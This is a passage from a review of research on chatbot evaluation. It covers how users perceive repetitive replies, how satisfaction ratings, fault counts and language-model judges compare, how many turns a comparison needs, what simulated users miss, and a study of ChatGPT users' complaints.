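MYLO's users had good reason to think that a chatbot like ChatGPT would do better. Such a chatbot processes the whole conversation each time it writes a reply, so it does not have to ask for something the user has already said. But this can also cause repetition, because if a language model's last two replies follow a pattern, its next reply is likely to follow it too.

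In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT, to build chatbots that asked about sleep, food, work and exercise. Each of 48 participants held eight short conversations in one sitting of less than 20 minutes, and could make up their answers. The researchers labelled 147 of the chatbots' 3,916 turns (3.8%) as repetitive, although they had adjusted a setting to discourage the model from reusing words.

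Even at that rate, 23 of the 48 participants saw at least one word-for-word repetition. Other repetitive turns shared only a template. When one participant described a plan for work, four chatbot turns in a row began with "That's" and some praise, then asked a question starting with "Can you". Each reply suited what the participant had just written, but participants noticed the pattern, and one complained of "a sentence template".

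Repetition preceded about 40% of the 91 conversations that ended without a proper goodbye. This figure is a poor measure of participants' patience, because the researchers had told them to move on if the chatbot kept repeating itself. A more useful finding for designers is that the amount of repetition depended heavily on the wording of the chatbot's instructions. Wei and colleagues wrote four versions, which led to 11, 39, 48 and 50 repetitive turns in roughly equal numbers of conversations.

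GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is far more capable than GPT-3. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 258 people who had a problem in their relationship. Of the participants, 130 discussed the problem for 20 to 30 minutes with Amanda, a chatbot that played a therapist, and the others did a writing exercise. The chatbot's users rated its usability at 4.19 out of 5 and the relevance of its replies at 4.41. They rated their agreement that its replies were repetitive at 3.15, where 5 meant strong agreement. This was the highest score for any fault they were asked about, and their answers varied more on this question than on any other in the two questionnaires.

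Amanda's instructions probably explain much of the repetition. The model was told to reflect what the client had said, offer validation and empathy, and ask a follow-up question, for at least 20 interactions, so users got the same three-part reply again and again. Observers who read the transcripts also rated repetitiveness as one of Amanda's weakest points. The researchers left out people who broke off the conversation, so the score may understate how much the repetition annoyed users.

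Amanda's users had only one session. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), by Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, reports on 125 adults with at least mild anxiety or depression who used a wellbeing chatbot in a two-week trial in late 2025. The researchers work for the company that developed the chatbot. The company paid participants to use it for an hour a week, and they typically had seven sessions.

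In a study by Graupensperger and colleagues, people liked that the chatbot was always available and did not judge them, but described its replies as repetitive and impersonal. One said it kept "using the same exact language", and another said every reply began with their name. The company revised the chatbot after the first and second of three successive groups of participants, but the complaint came up in all three. The researchers do not report how many people made it. They used a language model to identify themes in participants' answers, and the ratings they collected covered qualities such as trust and personalisation but not repetition.

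Users therefore still complained of repetition after language models replaced scripts, but the cause changed. A scripted chatbot runs out of prewritten lines, while a generative one can keep producing new lines but may keep giving them the same structure. It is still unknown whether users now encounter repetition less often, because none of these researchers gave a scripted and a generative chatbot to similar groups for the same number of weeks.

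### Asking the same thing in new words

*Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Interviews by a Virtual Agent* (Yun, Arjmand and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of wording. An animated chatbot called Marie asked people the same eight questions about depression every day for two weeks, and they answered by choosing from a menu. The researchers randomly assigned 105 people to three equal groups. One group heard the standard wording each day. The second heard rewordings that Marie chose from a set of 67, which language models had written and a psychologist had checked. The third heard the rewordings along with jokes, anecdotes and sympathetic remarks.

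After every session, participants answered the question "Did the agent feel repetitive?" on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.1 for the standard wording, 4.9 for the rewordings and 4.7 for the rewordings with small talk. These differences were not statistically significant, though with 35 people in each group the study could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

According to the abstract, however, participants found the rewordings significantly less repetitive. This claim is based on the open questions at the end of the study, where people who had heard the standard wording were more likely to mention repetitiveness. Their answers show what came to mind when they looked back over two weeks, which is weaker evidence than direct answers after each session.

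Marie probably still seemed repetitive because so much else stayed the same. Participants complained about her responses and about the menu of answers, which never changed. Each question also had only 7 to 11 versions, so some had to repeat over 14 days. The small talk amused some people and irritated others, including one who found it "ridiculously patronizing" to hear about a computer character's daily life.

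### When repetition helps

Rewording the questions in a depression questionnaire also makes it harder to tell whether a change in the answers over time reflects a change in the person. One rewording of a question about feeling depressed asked about changes in sleep patterns, which can have many other causes. Answers to the eight questions were also less consistent with one another when the wording varied, with a consistency score of 0.65 compared with 0.76 for the standard wording. Scores from both versions still correlated well with those from a second depression questionnaire.

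Users value some kinds of repetition. Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues found complaints about repetitive replies in seven studies, and three of those studies also reported that people liked a feature that recurs by design. In two, the feature was a daily check-in, which made users feel accountable, and in the third it was a weekly summary. These users seem to have wanted the routine without the repeated wording.

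Restating what someone has said can be useful because it lets them correct a misunderstanding. Among the turns that Wei and colleagues labelled repetitive because of similar wording, 58% restated the participant's answer before moving the conversation on. These restatements were useful, but their identical openings made them sound mechanical. Asking for the same information again is more annoying. One participant replied, "Come on dude," when asked how long a workout had lasted after already reporting an hour of cardio.

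People also need repetition to learn a skill. Edalat and colleagues asked their participants to practise for 20 minutes a day, and one said at the end that they had the tools but needed to "keep on repeating it". Even MYLO's similar questions sometimes helped. One 17-year-old found them frustrating when there was nothing to add, but said that at other times the questions showed that a problem was more complicated than it had seemed.

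### Novelty and dropout

People may enjoy a chatbot at first partly because it is new, and researchers call this temporary boost a novelty effect. One person who heard Marie's standard questions said that the task "lost its charm after the first few days". In the wellbeing trial, participants rated the chatbot's replies as less personal after a week than after their first session, but their ratings of its professionalism and of how safe they felt hardly changed. A loss of early enthusiasm alone should have lowered all the ratings. The pattern fits the idea that users need several sessions to notice that the replies follow a formula.

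This evidence is weak because data from two dates cannot show the shape of a decline. Yun and colleagues collected a rating from every session, which could have shown it, but they report only each group's average over the two weeks. A score that climbs steadily from 4 to 6 has the same average as one that stays at 5.

Average ratings can also mislead when people stop using a chatbot. Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's repetitiveness after a week, from 1 to 7, with 7 the most repetitive. Six give it 2 and four give it 5, so the average is 3.2. The four who gave it 5 are irritated enough to stop using it. By the fourth week the other six give it 3. The average is now 3.0, so the chatbot appears to have become less repetitive, although everyone who stayed found it more repetitive.

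Something similar may have happened with MYLO. Of the 24 people who began, 17 returned the first weekly survey, 14 the second, 12 the third and 13 the fourth. The researchers interviewed only people who completed the study. Those who left received only an optional survey about harmful effects, which one of them returned. Wrightson-Hester and colleagues attribute some of the early dropouts to a cumbersome login procedure. Nobody knows how many of the others left because their conversations with MYLO were repetitive.

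Paying participants reduces dropout, but their staying then shows little about whether they would have kept using the chatbot unpaid. In the wellbeing trial, 95% of participants remained after two weeks, but they could earn up to $275. Yun and colleagues required at least seven sessions for payment. That requirement was met by 80% of people who heard the standard wording, 97% of those who heard rewordings, and 89% of those who heard rewordings with small talk. The difference falls just short of statistical significance. If some people quit because the standard questions bored them, their complaints are missing from the final survey, and the benefit of rewording is larger than it appears.

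### How to measure perceived repetition

The studies differ so much in how they learned about repetition that their results cannot be put on one scale.

| Study | People | Time with the chatbot | Evidence on repetition | People who stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 48 | Under 20 minutes | Labels on the chatbot's turns | Excluded if they finished under half of the chats |
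| Vowels and colleagues | 130 | One session | One rating, observers' scores | Excluded |
| Yun and colleagues | 105 | 14 days | A rating after each session, open questions at the end | Missing from the final survey |
| Graupensperger and colleagues | 125 | 2 weeks | Open answers | Very few, because of payment |
| Wrightson-Hester and colleagues | 24 | 4 weeks | Interviews at the end | Asked only about harmful effects |
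| Edalat and colleagues | 32 | 6 weeks | Comments at the end | Excluded |

The simplest improvement is to ask users about repetition directly, because general questionnaires can miss it. MYLO scored 71 out of 100 for usability, which is above average, yet its users complained of going in circles. One question may not be enough, since "The chatbot uses the same phrases", "The chatbot asks me things I have already told it" and "Our conversations are much the same from day to day" describe different experiences. More varied wording might help with the first complaint but would not help with the second.

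Researchers should ask these questions in the same words on several dates, for example after the first session and at the end of weeks one, two and four. They can then report how the average changed, both for people who answered every time and for everyone who answered on each date. If the two changes differ, dropout is affecting the results.

Researchers should send anyone who stops using the chatbot a short message asking why, with repetition as one of the possible answers, and any payment for replying should not depend on how much the person used the chatbot. It also helps to ask permission for each conversation separately. Wrightson-Hester and colleagues plan to build such a request into MYLO, after only four people consented to a single request for all their conversations. By comparing a person's conversations with their ratings, researchers can find out whether someone who reports going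 in circles saw the same words, the same questions or only the same routine.

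## Ratings by users, fault counts by observers, judgements by models

Researchers were already comparing people's ratings with their conversations in the 1990s, when chatbots gave out train times by telephone. Callers' satisfaction ratings did not show what to improve, though callers seemed best placed to judge their own calls. One train system checked every detail with the caller ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"), while a rival included its guess in the next question and relied on the caller to object if it was wrong. The first system completed more calls successfully, but its calls were about twice as long. The researchers who compared the two could not tell whether success or call length mattered more.

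In *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed using users' satisfaction ratings to work out how much each part of a call contributed to their satisfaction.

### Breaking a satisfaction score into parts

They define a system's performance as

performance = α·N(κ) − (w₁·N(c₁) + w₂·N(c₂) + …)

Here κ measures task success. Before the trial, the researchers list the facts to be exchanged in each call, such as the departure city and the train time. Afterwards they compare this list with the facts the caller and the system exchanged. They use the same kappa statistic as for inter-rater agreement, which corrects for agreement by chance, so they can compare a system that covers four cities with one that covers forty.

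Each c is a cost, meaning anything in the conversation that designers want to keep low. Walker and colleagues use the total number of utterances and the number that repair misunderstandings. A count of repeated prompts would also qualify. N puts these measures on a common scale by subtracting each one's average over the whole trial and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the calls vary.

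The researchers ask callers how satisfied they were, then use linear regression to find the weights α and w that best predict those answers from κ and the costs.

Suppose two systems take equal numbers of calls. Over all the calls, κ averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and repeated prompts average 4 per call with a standard deviation of 4. The regression gives a weight of 0.4 to success and 0.6 to repeated prompts.

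| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success, κ | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| N(κ) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Repeated prompts per call | 6 | 2 |
| N(repeated prompts) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Performance | 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.4 × (−0.5) − 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.1 |

System B scores higher even though it handles fewer calls correctly, because these callers minded repeated prompts more than occasional failures. If the two weights were swapped, System A would score higher by the same margin.

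Once researchers have the weights, they can predict satisfaction on new calls without asking the callers. Walker and colleagues warn against applying the weights to other systems or tasks without further tests. Their figures are invented for illustration, so the paper explains the method but is not evidence about what real callers care about.

PARADISE needs a list of correct answers, which an open conversation doesn't have. Even when the task is finding train times, κ, its measure of task success, is the same for a system that suggests a slow train as for one that suggests an express. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, reports that researchers had come to use PARADISE much less because sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it. PARADISE also uses satisfaction ratings as the final measure of quality, which later work gave reasons to doubt.

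### Rating, choosing and comparing

To evaluate small-talk chatbots, researchers mostly asked crowdworkers to rate a chatbot from 1 to 5 or to choose between two. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* tested five versions of these methods on the same chatbots. Workers chatted for six turns each with Roller and colleagues' BlenderBot or with one of three altered versions. The researchers expected the unaltered BlenderBot to be best, so a good method would show this clearly.

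The table gives the full chatbot's win rate when workers judged which chatbot they would prefer to talk to. A rate of 50% means the method found no difference. For the two rating methods, the researchers drew ratings of both chatbots at random and counted how often the full one scored higher. For the methods that judged each reply, they left out the opening turns and counted the whole conversations that the full chatbot won.

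| Full chatbot compared with | Choosing between two replies at every turn | Choosing between two whole conversations | Rating each reply | Rating the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model with no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| A much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| The same model without its final training on conversations | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

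No method was best in every comparison. Differences in reply length stood out when workers saw two chatbots side by side, so a preference for longer replies can sway their votes. The version without conversational training often wrote replies that made little sense in context. The researchers suggest that this was obvious to people during the chat but less obvious to people reading the transcript later.

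The rating at the end of a conversation varied more than the other measures when the researchers split the data into batches and compared the results. Scores also shifted from day to day, perhaps because different workers were online, so the researchers had to test all four chatbots at the same time. Workers also judged each reply as it arrived, and their judgements of later replies influenced the final rating more than their judgements of earlier ones. A chatbot that repeats itself only early in a conversation may therefore get a better rating than one that repeats itself only near the end.

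### Which faults go with a low rating

Finch and colleagues tried replacing broad ratings with a count of named behaviours. They had 46 students hold 400 conversations with four of the best small-talk chatbots available in late 2021 and rate the quality of each conversation from 1 to 5. Paid annotators who had not taken part then judged the same conversations. They rated whole conversations and single turns, compared pairs, and marked whether each chatbot turn showed each of 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself, ignoring the user or inappropriately repeating information.

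Getting the annotators to agree took several attempts. In a first pilot, people applied up to nine labels at once, and agreement was 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like Cohen's kappa. When the researchers split the work into small tasks of one to four related labels, agreement rose to 0.49. Some of the rise came from using more graduate students, but agreement among graduate students alone also rose, from 0.39 to 0.50. In the main study, annotators agreed more closely on most of the behaviours than on the ratings or the comparisons.

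That result holds for carefully trained people. For each task, every annotator labelled three practice conversations, received corrections, and had to pass a test on the last one. The researchers also tried students and ordinary crowdworkers, but too few students took part and too few crowdworkers passed. Only the professional annotators labelled all five trial conversations.

The researchers then checked which chatbot behaviours predicted the students' ratings. Misjudging the user's emotions, errors of common sense, irrelevant replies, ignoring the user, self-contradiction and redundancy were all associated with lower quality ratings. The amount of knowledge the chatbot displayed predicted the ratings poorly. Counts of behaviours predicted the students' ratings better than the annotators' ratings of similar qualities did.

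Redundancy was among the rarer faults, appearing in about 5% of chatbot turns, compared with about 10% for ignoring the user and 15% to 20% for errors of common sense. It still helped to predict quality after the researchers had accounted for the other behaviours. Similarly, See and Manning had found that Alexa customers tolerated repetition less than any other error.

This evidence cannot prove that redundancy lowered the ratings, because a chatbot that repeats itself may have other faults that nobody labelled. The list of behaviours includes false statements of fact, but it does not separate claims that have gone out of date from claims that were never true.

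Annotators took a median of 15 minutes per conversation to count the behaviours on the shorter list that Finch and colleagues recommend, compared with less than 3 minutes to rate the whole conversation. The researchers suggest keeping the rating as a quick measure of overall quality and adding the counts to find out what is wrong.

### Users and observers disagree

Observers can label faults that are visible in the text. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, by Kim, Levy and Liu, tested whether they can also judge satisfaction, using conversations between customers and Alexa Prize chatbots. After the chat, Alexa asked customers to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with the chatbot again. Annotators estimated the customer's satisfaction in 929 of the conversations.

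The Spearman correlation between the estimates and the customers' own ratings was 0.22. This measure compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. One ranking accounted for only about 5% (0.22 squared) of the variation in the other.

At least three annotators listened to each thing the customer said and scored how satisfied the person sounded. Their agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they were not simply careless. But the average of these scores for a conversation correlated with the customer's own rating at only 0.28.

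Kim and colleagues think that a rating depends on things an outsider can hardly detect, such as how engaging the customer found the conversation. The wording of the rating question probably affected the ratings too, since someone can enjoy a chat without wanting another. Rating was also optional, so the study covers only the customers who chose to answer.

Users also disagree with one another. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, paid 107 crowdworkers to work with language models on mathematics problems or on documents such as emails and blog posts, and to rate the experience from 1 to 10. In 186 cases, two people had used the same model to write about the same kind of topic. Their ratings differed 78.5% of the time, and by more than one point 41.9% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from the conversations, since each person wrote different messages. But even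 a perfect observer would struggle to predict one person's rating if another person, given the same chatbot and task, would rate it differently.

Average ratings are easier to predict than individual ones because differences between users partly cancel out. Observers may therefore be able to rank chatbots in the same order as users would, even if they have little idea how satisfied any particular user was.

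### What standard questionnaires leave out

If observers cannot tell how users feel, researchers have to ask the users, often with a ready-made questionnaire. One of the most common is the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire, in which people rate their agreement with eight favourable and eight unfavourable statements from 1 to 5. Researchers reverse the ratings of the unfavourable statements, add up all the ratings and convert the total to a score out of 100. They usually treat 68 as the threshold for acceptable usability, a figure taken from an older questionnaire for software in general. The Chatbot Usability Questionnaire was still in use in 2026, for example in *Assessing the Feasibility, Usability, Acceptability, and Efficacy of an AI Chatbot*, a study of a chatbot that promotes sleep.

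Powell, Nour and colleagues (2023), in *Democratizing the Development of Chatbots to Improve Public Health*, print all 16 statements. Set against users' common complaints, they cover the following:

| Complaint | Statement in the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Repetition | None |
| Outdated answers | None |
| Irrelevant answers | "Chatbot responses were irrelevant" |
| Irritating style | Only "too robotic" and "unfriendly" |

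The statement that comes closest to covering outdated information is that the replies were "useful, appropriate, and informative". A user can agree with this before learning that an answer is outdated, as Ruth would have on Friday, before she found the museum closed.

Even the rating for irrelevant replies has little effect on the total score. Powell and colleagues gave the questionnaire to users of a scripted chatbot about vaccines, which scored 70.9. On average, users rated their agreement that its replies were irrelevant at 2.4. If every user had strongly agreed (5) and left their other answers unchanged, the score would have fallen by only about four points.

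The same study's questionnaire missed a problem with the chatbot's style. Users gave "unfriendly" an average of 1.5, close to the best possible result. But some of them also emailed the researchers, and one called the chatbot "a bit too friendly" while another objected to jokes and emojis in a conversation about serious information. Only 13 of the 33 people who started a conversation answered the questionnaire, which came at the end, so it also missed most of those who might have found the chatbot tiresome.

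Another questionnaire, the Bot Usability Scale, has 11 questions, including whether the chatbot is clear, keeps track of the context, gives only the information needed and answers accurately. *Person-based design and evaluation of MIA*, a study of a chatbot that interviews patients before a scan, reports the answers of 36 people. The question about giving only the information needed would detect some long-winded replies. The scale has no separate question on repetition or outdated information, and a user who thinks an answer is accurate may not know that it is old.

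Vowels and colleagues gave users of Amanda, a relationship chatbot, the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire and 17 questions of their own, which drew on therapists' ratings and earlier interviews. The questionnaire alone would not have shown how repetitive users found Amanda.

### How many turns a comparison needs

Suppose a company's chatbot repeats itself in 6% of its turns, and the company hopes that a new version does so in only 3%. If the company tests too few turns, chance could hide a real improvement or make one appear where there is none.

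Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference where there is none and want an 80% chance, known as the power, of detecting a real one. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of turns needed from each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and 80% power. With rates of 0.06 and 0.03, the sum in brackets is 0.0855 and the squared difference is 0.0009, so n is about 750.

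This assumes that the turns are independent, but turns from the same conversation are not. A chatbot that has started going in circles is likely to continue, while many other conversations contain no repetition at all. Ten turns from one conversation therefore provide less information than ten turns from ten conversations. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of chatbot turns per conversation and ρ is the correlation between turns in the same conversation. With ten turns and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The company then needs about 1,425 turns from each version, or 143 conversations.

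Longer conversations are a poor substitute for more conversations. If each had 30 chatbot turns instead of ten, the factor would be 3.9 and the company would need 2,925 turns from each version, or 98 conversations. Tripling the length would therefore reduce the number of conversations by only about a third. The number needed also depends heavily on the correlation. At 0.5, which is possible for a chatbot that gets stuck in loops, the company would need over 400 conversations of ten turns from each version.

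The study by Finch and colleagues was large for its field, with about 1,500 chatbot turns for each chatbot and about 15 per conversation. If turns in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.1, those 1,500 are equivalent to about 625 independent turns, slightly too few to tell a rate of 6% from one of 3% reliably. The study compared chatbots with an ordinary test of proportions, which does not account for this correlation, so the behaviour counts may have seemed better at telling chatbots apart than they were.

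Ratings need large samples too. Finch and colleagues calculate that 100 conversations per chatbot would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point difference on a 1-to-5 scale. Many real improvements are probably smaller than that.

Usability tests often have far fewer people. *Usability Testing of a Social Media Chatbot for Increasing Physical Activity Behavior* cites a recommendation of 26 participants. If 26 people each see ten chatbot turns, they will very probably encounter a fault that affects 3% of turns. A study of this size is therefore good for discovering that a fault exists, but far too small to show whether a new version has halved the fault's frequency.

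### Language models as judges

At the speed of the annotators in Finch and colleagues' study, people would need nearly 50 hours to label enough turns for the company's comparison. A language model can do it in minutes. Researchers give the model a conversation and a set of criteria and ask for a judgement. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) describes the two usual forms of judgement, a score for one conversation (from 0 to 10 in that study) and a choice between two conversations. Some instructions also ask the model to summarise the conversation or answer a fixed set of questions before it decides.

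Researchers use models as judges mainly because they are cheap and fast. A model can also apply the same instructions to a hundred thousand conversations without fatigue, and researchers can rerun it when they change the criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier work in which strong judges matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat.

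Model judges can agree with people more often than people agree with one another. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) showed crowdworkers 175 pairs of conversations and asked in which one the user was more satisfied. Two crowdworkers who saw the same pair agreed 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.19), while crowdworkers and model judges agreed 59.0% of the time (kappa 0.34).

If people share a rough common view but each adds some quirks, a judge that sticks to the common view will agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. Both models also called fewer ties than people did. Crowdworkers called 22% of pairs a tie, while one model did so for 0.6% and the other for 7.4%. A model that almost always names a winner can make two equally good chatbots look different.

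The crowdworkers in that study had only read the conversations. Models do much worse at matching the judgements of people who used the system themselves. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied a system that writes research reports tailored to each user. It interviewed users about what they liked and disliked, then tested whether four language models could predict those reactions. The models received six worked examples and information about each user, including papers and passages the person had highlighted. They did no better than always giving the most common answer, which would have been right two-thirds of the time.

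Dou and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's ratings of their crowdworkers' conversations correlated closely with the crowdworkers' own, at 0.83 for mathematics and 0.89 for documents. The difference lies mostly in what the researchers compared. Dou and colleagues averaged the ratings within 27 groups of about 17 conversations, each covering one model at one level of difficulty or on one type of document. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Some of the models were also much weaker than the others, which makes them easier to rank correctly. GPT-4o was the best of five candidate judges, so the figures are probably slightly too high.

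A model judge is therefore a reasonable starting point for choosing between two chatbots, but it cannot reliably identify which users were dissatisfied.

Model judges also have biases that people mostly lack, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* lists several. The order of two replies can affect which one a judge chooses, and judges tend to favour text written by a similar model, possibly because it is familiar. Consistent results can also be misleading. In one study, two small judges gave very similar results every time but agreed poorly with a panel of people.

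To reduce some of these problems, Dou and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. They also checked whether the models rated their own text higher, and found that they did not in that case. Researchers can also combine the judgements of several small models from different companies, which in one study agreed with people's judgements more closely than a single large model's did.

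Model judges remain hard to check on rare faults. If a chatbot repeats itself in 3% of its turns, a sample of 1,000 turns that people have labelled contains only about 30 repetitive ones. If a model judge finds 24 of those 30, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

### Simulated users

A judge model needs conversations to evaluate, so some researchers simulate the user with a second language model. Dou and colleagues tested how well this works by comparing simulated conversations with the 909 real ones their crowdworkers held. Each real conversation cost $5.33 or $6.50, depending on the task, while a simulated one cost about ten cents.

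Telling the model to act as a user worked only moderately well. In mathematics, it wrote messages of about 90 words, while people averaged 16, and it was much more polite. The researchers then gave it a profile of a particular person, including their message length, how they gave feedback and which parts of the mathematics they understood. With the profile, its messages shrank to 24 words, and the correlation between ratings from simulated conversations and those from real users, again over 27 groups, rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

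However, the profiles came from the real users' own conversations, so another team would have to collect real conversations first and then assume that the same profiles suit new chatbots. Dou and colleagues tried ten set-ups and report the best for each task, which again makes the figures look a little better than they would on fresh data.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, are more sceptical of simulated users. They took 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, from health to song lyrics, and had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks. Real people wrote 150 words per conversation. Simulated users built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 659, or 2,102 when the researchers gave them a detailed background to suit the task. Simulated users also revealed more about themselves and praised the chatbot far more. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users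 are easier to talk to than real people, so tests that use them may make chatbots look better than they are.

The exception was UserLM, a model trained on messages from real users. It wrote only 90 words per conversation, and its mix of praise, complaints and other reactions was much closer to real people's. Some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data, which probably helped.

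The two studies are compatible. Simulated users may rate every chatbot too generously and still rank the chatbots correctly, and Dou and colleagues mainly measured ranking. But this generosity is a serious problem for studying complaints. People who write short, unclear messages and object to bad answers create situations in which a chatbot misunderstands or starts repeating itself, and simulated users create fewer of them. Running more simulated conversations does not help, because it only narrows the confidence interval around a fault rate that may be too low.

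Companies also use simulated users to train chatbots, which adds the risk that a chatbot learns to suit one particular simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers trained assistants this way and then tested them with real people. How well an assistant did with people depended on which simulator it had trained with. Testing each assistant with simulators not used in its training revealed much the same weaknesses as testing it with people, so it is a sensible check before a more expensive user study.

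Simulated users probably cannot reveal some faults yet. Dou and colleagues simulated single sessions, so their results do not show whether a simulated user would tire of the same phrases after four weeks, as MYLO's users did. A simulated Ruth could complain about the answer to her question about the lift, but she would never arrive to find the museum closed, and the model playing her might have learned the same outdated opening time.

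## What users of ChatGPT and its rivals complain about

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and reached 100 million users in record time. People used it for exam questions, job applications and computer code, so their complaints could concern almost any kind of task. Researchers soon published catalogues of its failures, such as factual errors, faulty arithmetic and biased text. OpenAI had trained the model on people's judgements of its replies to make it follow users' intentions more closely. The catalogues gave reason to expect that users would complain mostly about wrong facts and bad reasoning, and less about being misunderstood.

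### Users hand in their own bad conversations

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected bad replies from ChatGPT users for *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*. They wanted to find out how often users run into a failure and how much they mind it, which a catalogue of failures cannot show.

To compile a list of possible complaints, they first searched for papers on the limitations of language models. They found 866 and kept the 59 that described faults a user would notice in a reply. From these they drew 19 specific faults and grouped them into seven categories.

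Next, they recruited 107 adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant looked through their ChatGPT conversations from the past 30 days, with the seven categories as a reminder of what might have gone wrong, and submitted at least two that contained a reply they were unhappy with. For each bad reply, they rated their dissatisfaction from 1 to 10, ticked one or more categories, rated each of those too and explained the problem in their own words. They also identified the message, if any, in which they had tried to get a better answer.

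Participants submitted 511 bad replies. The researchers removed conversations that participants barely remembered or had held for fun, along with any that used a model other than GPT-3.5, which powered the free version of ChatGPT. That left 377 bad replies from 94 people. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and today's models differ so much from it that the figures no longer apply to them. The method is still of interest because researchers rarely have users judge individual replies from conversations the users held for their own purposes.

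| What was wrong with the reply | Times ticked | Share of the 522 ticks | Share of the 377 bad replies | Average severity (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It misunderstood what the user wanted | 168 | 32% | 45% | 5.56 |
| It was too general or unoriginal | 107 | 20% | 28% | 5.09 |
| Its format or attitude was disappointing | 106 | 20% | 28% | 6.14 |
| It was inaccurate | 83 | 16% | 22% | 6.52 |
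| Its reasoning was hard to follow | 27 | 5% | 7% | 4.81 |
| It refused to answer | 27 | 5% | 7% | 6.37 |
| It was unethical, unlawful or biased | 4 | 1% | 1% | 6.25 |

Users complained most often of being misunderstood, contrary to what the catalogues suggested. Inaccurate replies were only the fourth most common complaint, but they bothered the users who received them more than any other fault did. The severity scores are less certain than the counts, because the researchers report only one statistically significant difference in severity between categories, the one between inaccurate and generic replies. Even so, the score of 6.14 for format and attitude suggests that style is not trivial.

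Misunderstanding may also be the most common complaint partly because the category is broad. A wrong answer, a refusal and an essay in the wrong tone all fail to give users what they wanted, and participants often ticked misunderstanding together with another complaint.

### What the 32% is a share of

Kim and colleagues report that misunderstood intent accounted for 32% of dissatisfaction. Participants could tick several categories for one reply, and the 32% is a share of all ticks (168 of 522). Misunderstood intent was ticked for 45% of the 377 replies.

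The 45% figure is easier to interpret because it is the share of bad replies that left the user feeling misunderstood. The 32% figure is a share of ticks, so it depends on how many boxes the researchers offer. If they had added a box for replies that were too long, and participants had ticked it 200 times without changing their other answers, misunderstood intent would have fallen to 23% of ticks but would still have applied to 45% of bad replies.

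Some participants submitted many more bad replies than others, so the researchers also calculated the share of misunderstandings for each person and averaged those shares. The average was 47%, so the few participants who submitted the most replies did not distort the result much.

These figures don't measure how often ChatGPT fails, because participants chose conversations that contained a bad reply and the researchers didn't count the conversations that went well. Someone who disliked four of the 400 replies they received in a month would have submitted the same evidence as someone who disliked four of 40.

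The pay also affected how many bad replies people submitted. Participants got £6 for two conversations with one bad reply each, then £0.75 for every further bad reply and £1.50 for every further conversation, up to five conversations. This rewarded people for finding fault with replies they might otherwise have accepted. The researchers read every submission and rejected complaints they found unconvincing, which limits the problem but introduces their own judgement of what should annoy a user.

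### Where repetition, old facts and tone ended up

The seven categories do not match the common complaints about repetition, outdated information and style.

The study has no separate category for repetition. The researchers mention repetitive output in their description of replies that are too general or unoriginal, so participants who were tired of it would probably have chosen the same category as those who received bland essays.

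Complaints about outdated information fall under two categories. ChatGPT was inaccurate when it gave an old fact as current, and it refused to answer when it said that it knew nothing after September 2021. Complaints about tone also fall under two categories, since the wrong tone can be a sign that the chatbot misunderstood the request or can make the reply unpleasant to read. The researchers list flattery under both inaccuracy and format, and excess length only under format.

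This makes some sense, because an old fact can mislead a user, while a refusal only leaves them without an answer. But readers can't count the complaints about outdated facts from the published table, because its cells also include many other complaints. Counting them would require rereading the participants' explanations, which the researchers have released with the conversations.

If Ruth, the museum visitor, had handed in her conversation a week later, the method would have let her report the outdated opening time, and her question about the lift would have counted as misunderstood intent. But there was no obvious category for the repeated sentence about Mill Street.

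### What users did about a bad reply

Kim and colleagues also classified what participants did next. In about a third of cases, participants did nothing more to fix the problem. One said they had stopped because "there was no common understanding". Otherwise, participants mostly clarified what they wanted by adding detail, background or a condition such as "make it shorter", which they rated 6.04 out of 10 for effectiveness. Pointing out an error scored 4.19, and repeating the request 4.04.

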